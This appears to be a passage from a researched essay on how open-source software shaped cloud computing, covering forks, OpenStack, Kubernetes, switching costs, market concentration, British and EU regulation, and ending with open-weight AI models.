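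Forks kept open versions of Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform available, and users could move to them without starting again. But a licence change does not usually lead to a fork. Foster found only five lasting forks among the roughly 18 projects, all after licence changes at Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp. Users of most of the other programs had the same legal right to fork, but nobody with enough money and programmers did so.

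Amazon benefited most clearly from OpenSearch, and Amazon and Google from Valkey. They could keep selling familiar services without paying Elastic or Redis for a licence, and other companies now help to maintain the code. Smaller providers also gained. WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* reported that Elastic's change affected ElasticPress.io, a hosted search service for WordPress websites. Such a company could hardly have maintained a search engine alone, but it could use OpenSearch, which Amazon was paying to maintain.

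If Elasticsearch had never been open source, Amazon would probably still have sold a search service. It could have bought a licence from Elastic or built an imitation, as it later did with MongoDB. Small hosting companies would have had more trouble, because they could not have afforded to build one. Elastic would have faced less direct competition, but it would probably also have had fewer users, because giving the program away had attracted so many.

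## OpenStack and Kubernetes as routes to a portable cloud

A fork such as OpenSearch or Valkey keeps one program open, but a business that rents its computing from Amazon may depend on dozens of Amazon's services. Two open-source projects were meant to reduce that dependence. OpenStack is software that any organisation can use to run a cloud, and it was supposed to give customers more providers to choose from. Kubernetes provided a common way to run applications on whichever cloud the customer picked.

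### Software for running a cloud

A cloud customer who asks for a computer usually gets a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a complete one. To supply it, the provider's software checks that the customer has permission, finds a physical computer with room, starts the virtual machine, connects it to storage and a network, and records its use for billing. Amazon wrote its own software for these jobs and kept it closed. OpenStack is a set of open-source programs that do much the same jobs on standard hardware.

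The hosting company Rackspace and NASA launched OpenStack in July 2010. Rackspace wanted technology to build a large cloud of its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenStack's Other Worldly Origins + AWS Rivalry* (2013). The original mission, as given in OpenStack's *Introduction*, was to serve both public clouds, which their owners rent out, and private clouds, which organisations run for themselves. The software was meant to be "simple to implement and massively scalable". Randy Bias, who founded an early OpenStack company, told Fortune (2017) that people expected OpenStack to become the Linux of data centres and let companies build clouds like Amazon's.

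### Why OpenStack's public clouds fell behind

HP was eager to challenge Amazon in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that by February 2015 a senior HP executive was saying the company did not aim to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By the end of 2016, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which took over HP's business computing, had cut back their OpenStack public clouds. According to Fortune (2016), the largest remaining supporters of OpenStack in that market were telephone companies and Rackspace, which had also become a partner of Amazon and Microsoft. By then Amazon's cloud was approaching $13 billion in annual revenue.

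Capital is probably the most important explanation. OpenStack saved a new provider the cost of writing cloud software, but the provider still had to pay for data centres, networks and servers before it had many customers. The *Summary of final decision* (2025) from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, found that a provider cannot recover much of this investment if it fails, and that larger providers have lower average costs. HP and Cisco could have afforded to spend more. But Amazon had started renting out machines four years before OpenStack existed, and a company that expected to remain smaller and more expensive than Amazon had little reason to spend billions to catch up.

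OpenStack was also complicated. The software was free, but its many components were hard to assemble, and the people who could do it were expensive. Complexity is a better explanation for why some ordinary companies gave up on OpenStack than for HP's retreat, since HP had plenty of engineers. OpenStack also did much better in private clouds, where it became the leading open-source platform within seven years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenStack's private route to market*. If complexity had been the main obstacle, OpenStack should have struggled at least as much in private clouds, because their owners often had less expertise than a professional cloud provider.

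If the smaller providers' OpenStack clouds had worked identically, customers could have treated them as one large system and moved freely among them, which would have given the providers a shared advantage. But providers chose different components and added their own features, so a program written for one OpenStack cloud might need changes to run on another. OpenStack added interoperability to its mission only in February 2016.

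OpenStack also promoted its own APIs instead of copying Amazon's, so customers who left Amazon had to rewrite software. Supporters hoped OpenStack would attract more users and developers than Amazon and then set the standard. Simon Wardley, a writer on cloud strategy, criticised this plan early on and called OpenStack a dead duck, according to ITPro's *OpenStack take-up set for warp factor 10 on its 3rd birthday*. He was right about the public cloud, because Amazon stayed larger and most customers had no reason to learn a second set of APIs.

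Slow development may have contributed too. Amazon could decide by itself to add a database or another managed service, while OpenStack's many corporate members had to agree on what to build. Fortune blamed "too many cooks in the kitchen". The effect of slow development is hard to separate from that of the lack of capital, since a company with more money could have built more services on top of the shared code.

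### Where OpenStack survived

CERN has used OpenStack since 2013 to divide its machines among physicists. Telecoms firms run their networks on it, and European companies including OVHcloud and Deutsche Telekom sell public clouds based on it. Some of their customers want a sovereign cloud, which keeps their data and operations under local control.

OpenStack (2025) estimated that its software ran on more than 55 million processor cores, the units of a chip that each carry out instructions. The OpenInfra Foundation's *OpenInfra Software Adoption Surges, Spurred by Growth in OpenStack Deployments* described an earlier survey that counted 25 million cores and listed China Mobile, Walmart Labs and Yahoo among users with over a million each. These figures come from the project's promoters, who survey its users, and OpenStack's website still gives 45 million. Even so, the figures are far too large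 for OpenStack to have fallen out of use.

OpenStack freed these organisations from paying for commercial cloud software or renting from Amazon. Most of them already had buildings, engineers and a large, fairly steady demand for computing. Without OpenStack, they could have used other open programs such as CloudStack, though fewer companies would have shared the cost of maintaining them. The public cloud market would probably look much the same if OpenStack had never existed.

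### Containers and orchestration

Kubernetes, by contrast, did not require anyone to build a rival to Amazon. It relies on containers, which package a program with the supporting files it needs so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, usually Linux, so they start faster and use less memory than virtual machines.

The company Docker made containers popular, but its early tools managed them on only one machine at a time. A large website may need hundreds of containers on dozens of machines. Some part of a system that size is always failing, as Joe Beda, a co-creator of Kubernetes, explains in Increment's *Joe Beda* (2021). Orchestration means deciding which machine runs each container and keeping all the containers running.

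An engineer using Kubernetes might write a file specifying six copies of a shop's checkout program, each with one gigabyte of memory. Kubernetes finds machines with enough room and starts the copies. If a machine running two of them breaks down, Kubernetes starts two replacements elsewhere. It can also introduce a new version of the program a few copies at a time and restore the old one if something goes wrong. The file describes the result the engineer wants and need not mention particular machines, so most of it works on any provider's cloud.

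### Why Google gave Kubernetes away

Google had long managed its own services with a similar internal system called Borg. In 2013 Beda, Craig McLuckie and Brendan Burns proposed an open-source system based on that experience, partly to help Google compete with Amazon, according to IBM's *The history of Kubernetes*. Google released it the following year.

Google's cloud was well behind Amazon's, and Beda says the company needed a competitive advantage. Amazon would remain the safe choice if businesses kept comparing the two providers' virtual machines, so Google wanted them to think about applications the way its own engineers did. Beda also says Kubernetes would have had much less impact if customers could have used it only on Google's cloud. As the smaller provider, Google stood to gain from making it easy to switch providers, much as DEC had when it backed the X Window System against Sun.

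Other companies would have been reluctant to depend on Kubernetes if Google could change it to suit itself. Google brought in Red Hat early, then helped set up the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which was announced alongside version 1.0 in July 2015 and took over the project. Fortune (2015) noted that Amazon already had an unrelated container service and that the foundation could help Google spread its own model. Amazon joined the foundation in 2017 and began selling a managed Kubernetes service the next year. Google had persuaded the market leader to support its standard, but Amazon still rented out the machines that ran the software.

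The foundation also wanted to avoid OpenStack's problem with incompatible versions. Since 2017 it has run a conformance programme in which vendors run the same published tests on their products and submit the results. The tests check, for example, that a standard command starts a container and that containers can reach one another over the network. Vendors that pass can call their product certified and use the Kubernetes name in it, but they have to repeat the tests for newer versions. Anyone else can sell a changed version under another name. The programme is therefore much less restrictive than Google's Android contracts, and close to the alternative that European judges thought Google could have used.

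If Google had kept Kubernetes to itself, businesses could have used Docker's orchestration software or Mesos, both of which were open source, so some portable system would probably have emerged. It is less likely that every large provider would have supported the same one, and Amazon's own container service might have become the default for many more customers.

### Moving an online shop

Suppose an online shop runs on Amazon's Kubernetes service and wants to move to Google's. Its pages, shopping basket and checkout are separate programs in containers. It also rents a database, file storage and several supporting services from Amazon.

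| Part of the shop | What its engineers have to do |
|---|---|
| Programs in containers | Copy them to Google. The code stays the same unless it calls Amazon's other services. |
| Kubernetes files | Keep most of them, including the number of copies and memory limits. Change settings for storage and other services specific to Amazon. |
| Networking | Rebuild the private network, firewall rules and load balancer, which shares visitors among the copies. Point the shop's web address to the new system. |
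| Identity and access rules | Write new rules for which employees and programs may read orders, change prices or use other services. |
| Database | Copy the data. Rewrite parts of the programs as well if the database is proprietary. |
| Product photographs | Copy the files and change the programs' storage settings. |
| Monitoring | Recreate the charts and alarms that warn staff when the checkout slows down or fails. |

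The database needs the most care because customers keep placing orders during the move. The engineers first copy the existing records, then send each new change to the copy. Once the two databases match, the engineers briefly stop taking orders, check that nothing is missing and direct customers to the new shop. If they switch too early, some orders may exist only in the old database.

If moving the programs took 40 days of engineers' time without Kubernetes and 5 days with it, and everything else took 80 days either way, Kubernetes would reduce the total from 120 days to 85, or by 29 per cent. If 30 of the remaining days were spent rewriting programs for a different database, the shop could have saved almost as much time by choosing an open-source database that both providers offer.

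Real customers describe similar difficulties. The CMA's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024) identifies differences in managed services, identity and access systems and the skills staff need as obstacles to switching, which Kubernetes and Terraform can reduce but not fully overcome. In its response, Microsoft called Kubernetes one of the most meaningful innovations for making cloud applications portable. Both views are reasonable, since an application can be easy to move even when the services around it are not. But Microsoft was defending itself in a competition investigation and had an interest in emphasising the easier part.

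Amazon and Microsoft also told the CMA that they had an incentive to make their clouds work with others, because some customers refuse to be locked in. The CMA was not convinced this incentive was enough. Easier switching helps a provider win its rivals' customers, but it also helps rivals take that provider's customers or force it to lower prices.

### How many companies use several clouds

Kubernetes raised hopes of a more open market. Beda, who later co-founded Heptio to help businesses use Kubernetes, saw the software as a "counterbalance to the concentration of power" among cloud providers. GeekWire (2019) reported that companies were paying close attention to its potential as a bridge between clouds, though many people thought the hype far exceeded actual use.

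The CMA's 2025 decision found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed cloud provider each year. That figure may exclude companies that moved one application and left the rest where they were, so it doesn't measure how many workloads move between clouds. The decision found that using several clouds was more common than switching, but still uncommon among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers did it more often, but usually spent most of their money with one main provider. The CMA cautions in *Appendix I* that its estimates of the use of several clouds show only its general scale.

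A company can use two clouds without being able to move anything between them. It might run its website on Amazon's cloud and analyse its sales on Google's, with no connection between the two. The CMA's *Appendix C* distinguishes this siloed use from other arrangements, including mirrored and integrated ones. A company that runs the same application on both clouds has much better evidence that it could leave either. Surveys that count every company with two providers therefore exaggerate how portable applications are.

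Some customers could make their systems more portable but choose not to. They told the CMA that lock-in was an acceptable trade-off for the convenience of a provider's managed services. Others preferred software that works on any cloud, even though running it took more effort. Low switching rates therefore do not prove that Kubernetes failed technically, but they suggest that it has not made leaving a provider a routine decision.

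### How 37signals left Amazon

37signals, which makes the project-management program Basecamp and the email service HEY, published unusually detailed accounts of leaving the cloud. *Our cloud spend in 2022* reports an Amazon bill of $3,201,564 for the year. HEY ran on Amazon's Kubernetes service, so part of it was already portable, as in the shop example. But Kubernetes and Amazon's rented machines accounted for only $759,983, or 24 per cent of the bill. Databases, search and temporary data storage cost about $1.1 million, and file storage $907,838.

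In 2023 the company moved HEY and six other applications to its own servers. It replaced Amazon's managed databases with MySQL and its OpenSearch service with Elasticsearch, so open-source software made the move much easier. Kubernetes was less important, because the company kept its applications in containers but managed them with Kamal, a simpler open-source tool it wrote itself.

The servers cost about $700,000. David Heinemeier Hansson, the company's co-owner and chief technology officer, reported that the annual cloud bill fell to $1.3 million in 2024, all of it for file storage under a four-year contract (Hansson (2024), in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years*). He expected leaving the cloud entirely to save well over $10 million in five years. The company needed the same number of people to run its own servers as it had needed when it used the cloud.

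File storage was the last part to move. Hansson (2025), in *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit*, put the Amazon bill at almost $1.5 million a year, or roughly $7.5 million over five years. The new storage hardware cost about $1.5 million and five years of support just under $1 million, for a total of roughly $2.5 million. The hardware accepted the same commands as Amazon's storage service, so the applications needed few changes.

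37signals still had to copy about five billion files. Jeremy Daer, the programmer who did much of the work, explains in the company's *Moving Mountains of Data off S3* that just listing the files in a very large collection could take days. His team wrote its own copying tool because commercial services would have cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Checking that all the files had arrived cost as much as copying them. Amazon waived an egress fee of about $250,000 on condition that the company removed everything within an agreed period.

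### Who could not copy 37signals

These savings are the company's own figures, and Hansson is a vocal critic of the cloud. The savings also depend on unusual advantages. 37signals had kept servers in a rented data centre since 2010, and the current version of Basecamp already ran mostly on its own machines. The new equipment fitted into space and power the company was already paying for. A company that had always used the cloud would have to rent that space and might have to hire people who knew how to run servers.

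Hansson himself advises some businesses to stay in the cloud. A new company may need less than one whole computer, and a company with huge swings in demand would have to buy machines that usually sat idle. In *Why we're leaving the cloud*, he recalls that 300,000 people signed up for HEY in its first three weeks, when the company had expected 30,000 in six months. Amazon could supply the extra machines immediately. In *The Big Cloud Exit FAQ*, he suggests that the cloud may suit companies whose demand regularly reaches five or ten times its normal level.

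Companies with few experienced engineers would also struggle, as Austin points out in a reply to Hansson. So would those whose programs depend on services that only one cloud offers. Daly argues in *The cloud isn't the issue, you're just using it wrong* that customers should rent services instead of servers. A small firm that takes this advice can avoid running its own databases and message systems, but it will have much more to replace if it leaves.

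Hardware has also become much more expensive since 37signals left the cloud. *Those Who Left the Cloud Made a Killing* (Vonng, 2026) reports that the storage system 37signals bought for $1.5 million now lists for $19 million. Large buyers rarely pay list price, but a company that did would spend far more than the $7.5 million 37signals would have paid Amazon over five years at its old rate. Vonng, who develops software for companies that run their own databases, concludes that buying servers now makes sense mainly for larger firms. Smaller firms can still rent basic machines and run open-source databases on them, which would make it easier to change providers.

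Vonng also argues that being able to leave helps a customer negotiate, and credits this for 37signals' low storage price and free data transfer. The argument is plausible in general, since Munich got a cheaper offer from Microsoft by considering Linux, but it fits 37signals less well. The company signed its storage contract in 2021, two years before it moved its applications, and Amazon had promised free transfers to all departing customers in March 2024, according to The Stack.

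## How concentrated cloud computing is and why customers stay

Most cloud customers stay with the provider they first chose, and most of their cloud spending goes to three companies. 37signals was able to leave Amazon's cloud because it had experienced staff and space in a data centre.

### Market shares and capital spending

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). No other company had more than 4 per cent. Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points in a year, but its quarterly cloud sales rose by $13 billion, to $46 billion.

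The big three's combined share grew quickly and then levelled off. In 2022 all other providers together were losing about three points of market share a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q3 Cloud Spending Up Over $11 Billion from 2021 Despite Major Headwinds*. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the big three's share rising more slowly, from 61 per cent in late 2023 to 63 per cent in late 2025. A year later it was back to about 61 per cent, and demand for AI had brought SpaceX and Anthropic into Synergy's top ten for the first time. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

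In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment that year, up from about $131 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, roughly double its 2025 total. Microsoft had spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025. These totals cover more than the cloud (Amazon's includes warehouses), but data centres and AI chips account for most of the growth. OVHcloud, one of Europe's largest providers, had total revenue of only about €1.1 billion in financial year 2025. Despite their spending, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity in autumn 2026, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

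### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. In the worldwide cloud market, the three largest companies contribute 1,293 (26² + 19² + 16²) and the smaller companies on Synergy's list add only about 65, for a total of roughly 1,360. American merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure the cloud market is well below that threshold.

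Britain's CMA measured the cloud market in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. It separated infrastructure services (basic processing, storage and networking) from platform services (ready-made tools such as managed databases). The CMA published each market share only as a range, so the concentration index calculated from those shares is also a range.

| | Worldwide, all cloud services, late 2026 | UK and EEA, infrastructure, 2024 | UK and EEA, platforms, 2024 |
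|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Google | 16% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| HHI | about 1,360 | 1,825 to 3,400 | 525 to 1,800 |

The lowest figure for infrastructure, with each large provider's share at the bottom of its range, is 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, which still counts as highly concentrated by the American standard. The middle of the ranges gives about 2,500.

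Geography explains part of the gap between the worldwide and European results. Chinese companies such as Alibaba hold about 10% of the worldwide market that Synergy measures, but few British businesses use them. Excluding these companies raises the worldwide index to about 1,650.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each source counts. Synergy combines infrastructure and platforms, and its list includes companies such as Snowflake and Databricks, whose data services run largely on the big three's machines. A customer who moves from an Amazon database to Snowflake may still be using Amazon's data centres. The CMA concluded that independent platform sellers put little competitive pressure on infrastructure providers because the sellers depend on those providers. The CMA's infrastructure figure is therefore the better guide to who controls the machines.

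### What the British regulator found

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, studied the cloud market and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. In its final decision, published on 31 July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition was not working well.

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. Despite this growth, the cost of data centres keeps most potential competitors out, and it is probably why OpenStack's public clouds failed. Customers also prefer providers with a wide range of services, which take years to develop.

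Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital (the return investors require) for several years. Such profits can be a reward for efficiency or for taking an early risk, but that explanation is less convincing when they last for years and so few customers switch provider. The CMA did not estimate how much customers were overpaying, but it calculated that prices 5 per cent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

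The low switching rate is weaker evidence by itself, since satisfied customers also stay. But many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds currently outweighed the benefits. Clouds differ in the services they offer and the skills they require, which Kubernetes only partly overcomes, and programs slow down when they exchange data between distant clouds. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* had already found that customers must put extra effort into reconfiguring their data and applications.

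The CMA rejected some complaints about the large providers. It found that rivals could profitably compete with the discounts offered to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. It also found that free credits for new customers were not harming competition, though they might if they became more generous.

ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* describes how Amazon and Microsoft both rejected the report. Microsoft argued that the CMA had ignored how dynamic the market was, and Amazon called the proposed intervention unwarranted. Their argument has become somewhat stronger since, because Google has grown quickly and AI companies have entered the market. But most newcomers specialise in AI computing, so a business that wants to move an ordinary website and its databases has few new providers to choose from.

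### Egress fees and the cost of moving

Providers usually let customers bring data in free but charge an egress fee to take it out. The CMA could not judge the effect of these fees from what customers paid, because low payments might mean that the fees were low or that they deterred customers from moving data. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore uses records of how much data British customers stored with each of the big three, and calculates what they would have paid at list prices to move all of it out once.

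The average fee was less than 10 per cent of a customer's annual cloud bill. Spread over a typical three-year contract, the fee was below 5 per cent a year for at least nine in ten customers. The smallest customers would have paid a larger share than most, and a few would have paid more than 10 per cent a year.

Amazon and Microsoft objected that many customers get discounts and that an average weighted by spending would be lower. The CMA replied that such an average would mostly describe large customers. Oracle, a smaller competitor, thought the method understated the problem, because a $10 million fee alarms managers even if it is a small percentage of the bill.

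Microsoft also cited internal figures on how little its customers spent on data transfers, and called the fees negligible. The CMA's *Appendix P* responds that those figures do not show whether the fees influenced customers' decisions. According to the CMA's *Appendix O*, asking customers directly is also problematic, because a company may never have considered the fees if technical difficulties had already stopped it from switching.

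The online shop in the Kubernetes example shows how the fee compares with the work. Suppose it stores 100 terabytes, or 100,000 gigabytes. Amazon's standard list price in London starts at 9 cents a gigabyte and falls in steps to 5 cents for very large transfers. Ignoring a small free allowance, the shop would pay:

- 10,000 gigabytes at $0.09 = $900
- 40,000 gigabytes at $0.085 = $3,400
- 50,000 gigabytes at $0.07 = $3,500

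The fee totals $7,800. The move also takes 85 days of engineers' time, which costs $68,000 at $800 a day. Waiving the fee would reduce the cost of leaving by only about 10 per cent. If the shop had used an open-source database that both providers offer, it would have saved 30 days of rewriting, or $24,000, about three times the fee.

A company with ten times as much data and equally simple programs would pay $53,800 in fees, or 44 per cent of the total. Fees also matter more to companies that use two clouds permanently. Copying 20 terabytes from one to the other every month would cost $21,000 a year at the same prices, and a waiver for departing customers would not cover it.

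*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) calls abolishing egress fees "benignly unproductive" and argues that lawmakers should address how large providers bundle their products. Its view of abolishing the fees is right for a company like the shop, but too dismissive for companies with a lot of data.

### Microsoft's software licences

Many businesses depend on Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, and want to run them in the cloud. To offer these programs, Amazon and Google have to buy licences from Microsoft, which is also their competitor. The CMA found that the wholesale price Microsoft charges them for some products can be higher than the retail price it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure.

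Suppose Microsoft charges Amazon $50 a month for a licence that costs an Azure customer $40. If each company also charges $60 for the machine, the total is $110 from Amazon and $100 from Microsoft. Amazon can match Microsoft's total only by cutting $10 from its price for the machine, even if its machines are as good and as cheap to run as Microsoft's. Microsoft also withholds some products from Amazon and Google, and usually doesn't let customers bring licences they already own to those companies' clouds.

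The CMA concluded that this made both rivals less competitive. It found that customers used some of the programs far more on Azure than on the other two clouds, and thought the licensing terms were at least part of the reason. Some of the difference may be because companies loyal to Microsoft's software also like its cloud.

Open-source software gives customers a way around this problem. A business that runs Linux and an open-source database can compare the three clouds without paying for Microsoft software licenses on any of them. But a company with 20 years of programs written for Windows and SQL Server would have to rewrite many of them first.

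### Voluntary promises in Britain

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the board decided not to start investigations into that status for now, and relied instead on steps the companies had offered. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out those steps.

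Both companies agreed to let British customers move their data out free for at least 180 days after deciding to switch, even if the customers are moving only one service. For customers who use several clouds at once, the companies will charge no more than their own cost of transferring the data. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the decision sensible and pragmatic in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. An executive at Civo, a smaller British provider, warned in the same article that voluntary promises are hard to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *How the UK Retreated on Cloud* said that the board "blinked". *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the regulator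 has no legal framework for enforcing the promises and would lose time if it had to start a formal investigation later.

The objection is weaker for egress fees, because Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write the fee terms into their contracts, so customers can insist on them. It is stronger for technical changes, because a promise to keep improving how clouds work together is vague and each company can decide how much effort to make.

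*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had connected their data centres to Google's and dropped fees for customers who switch. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access rights across clouds and to move systems between providers. In November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA began asking developers about access management and Kubernetes. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

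Both companies also offer AI tools to help with a move, which could matter more than free transfers because they reduce the engineering work that made up nearly 90 per cent of the shop's costs. If the tools halved that work, the shop would save $34,000. The CMA expects AI coding agents to help customers switch, but the companies designed some of their migration tools to move customers from their own machines into the cloud, and it is too early to know how well they work for moving customers out.

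Microsoft offered no significant change to its licensing, so the CMA opened a separate investigation into its business software in May 2026. Smaller software companies and cloud providers strongly supported giving Microsoft strategic market status. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, reports that 25 organisations backed the designation and that the Open Cloud Coalition put the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year. The coalition's members include Google, so its estimate is not neutral.

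In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft that status for its business software, including Windows, Office and its databases. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with others. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a 13 February 2027 deadline for the final decision. Licensing terms for rival clouds are among the first things the regulator wants to examine.

### The European Union's rules

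The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge only its own costs for the switch, and from that date it may charge nothing. It may still charge customers who use several clouds at once for data transfers, but only at cost.

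The law's technical duties depend on the service. Providers of basic infrastructure must help a departing customer get comparable results from the new provider. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format, but do not have to make a competitor's database behave like their own. The law also allows early-termination penalties on fixed-term contracts. The law therefore removes most of the shop's $7,800 fee but little of its $68,000 engineering cost.

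The Act has already affected customers outside the EU. Microsoft extended its at-cost transfers to customers in Britain in September 2025, and both companies promised to apply any European technical standards there too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting some older contracts from most of the switching duties, but not from the ban on charges.

That month the Commission also opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on companies designated as gatekeepers between businesses and their customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds did not meet the Act's usual size thresholds, partly because the thresholds count users in a way that suits consumer apps better than business computing. Two of the investigations are meant to determine whether the clouds should count as gatekeepers anyway. The third is meant to assess whether the Act's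 rules, which lawmakers wrote largely with consumer platforms in mind, can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

The Commission aimed to finish the first two within 12 months and the third within 18, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. This timetable runs to November 2026 for Amazon and Microsoft and to May 2027 for the wider question. Either company will have six months to comply if the Commission designates it.

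### Schleswig-Holstein's move to open-source software

European governments have reasons besides price to worry about depending on American companies. American law can require those companies to hand over data they store abroad, and sanctions could cut off a service. In January 2026, Amazon responded by opening a separate European cloud in Germany with staff based in the EU. This gives customers more local control, although Amazon still owns the cloud.

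In 2024 the government of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, an open-source suite, and later from Windows to Linux. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source programs. In December 2025 the state said that almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026.

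After the change, some employees, especially in the courts and the police, complained about email failures. The minister in charge acknowledged mistakes. Most of the workplaces that had not switched used specialist programs that needed Word or Excel. Munich had the same kind of problem with LiMux.

Schleswig-Holstein's own figures suggest that a large public body can now leave Microsoft's office software at a reasonable cost. This is easier than leaving a cloud, because documents and emails use fairly standard formats. The state could also run the new software at Dataport, an IT company it owns jointly with other German states. A town council without a data centre would have to rent one, possibly from Amazon or Microsoft.

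### The benefits of scale

Large providers can offer better service as well as lower average costs, and customers praised their quality and innovation to the CMA. A small business can rent one machine for an hour, which was hardly possible before Amazon offered it. A provider with a million customers can fund a $100 million security team at $100 per customer, while a company that runs its own servers may have nobody watching them at night.

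The high returns suggest that Amazon and Microsoft kept part of these savings instead of passing them all on to customers. The CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen. Concentration also means that many customers can lose service at the same time, though each may be safer with Amazon than on its own. In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's American regions disrupted banks, shops and messaging services around the world.

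### Whether open source affected concentration

Open source gave large cloud companies free inputs, and some critics argue that this sped up concentration. Amazon paid no licence fee for Linux and could sell Elasticsearch without writing it. But a small provider could use the same programs and save as much on each machine.

Without open source, a small provider would probably have struggled more, because it could not have bought or imitated programs as easily as Amazon could. Open-source programs did help Amazon more than small providers in managed services, partly at the expense of database makers, but this does little to explain why so few companies own large data centres.

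Others believe open source slowed concentration. The best evidence comes from Microsoft's licensing. Without Linux and substitutes such as FreeBSD, Amazon and Google might have needed Windows or a commercial Unix on nearly all their machines. Microsoft could then have raised its rivals' costs across the whole market, instead of only for customers who want its programs. Open code probably helped keep one company from dominating the cloud.

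Another possibility is that open source made almost no difference, because the main obstacle was always the cost of data centres. The CMA's market-share figures fit this explanation. Concentration is highest in infrastructure, where a competitor needs buildings and machines, and lower in platforms, where it can start with open-source code and rent the infrastructure. Small providers also kept losing share in 2022, although OpenStack and Kubernetes were both free by then. Newcomers eventually gained share with large investments and a new source of demand.

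The cloud market would probably have been concentrated with or without open code. Open code probably affected which companies led, and it helped their smaller rivals, as well as customers who wanted to avoid Microsoft's licences. These conclusions rest on indirect comparisons, since no cloud industry developed without open-source software.

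## Open-weight AI models and the computing they need

Apache runs on almost any computer, so a small publisher could use it without renting anything from a large company. The best open-weight AI models need much more powerful hardware. Anyone can download the leading one, but few organisations own machines that can run it. A single copy takes up most of the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and training a successor takes many such servers.

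### What a downloadable model gives its user

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each up to about a word long.

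In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Fewer models are open-source, among them OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

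Weights alone are still useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building, whereas with a closed model it would have to send them to the developer or a cloud company. It can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the hospital's own examples. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K3 to reason more briefly and called the result Ember-1. Writing fewer tokens per answer makes a model cheaper to run. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning, but they don't give customers the changed weights.

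Nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can retire it, alter it, raise its price or refuse a customer, but a company with its own copy of an open model can keep using the same version for as long as its licence and hardware allow. But users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot then recall it, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

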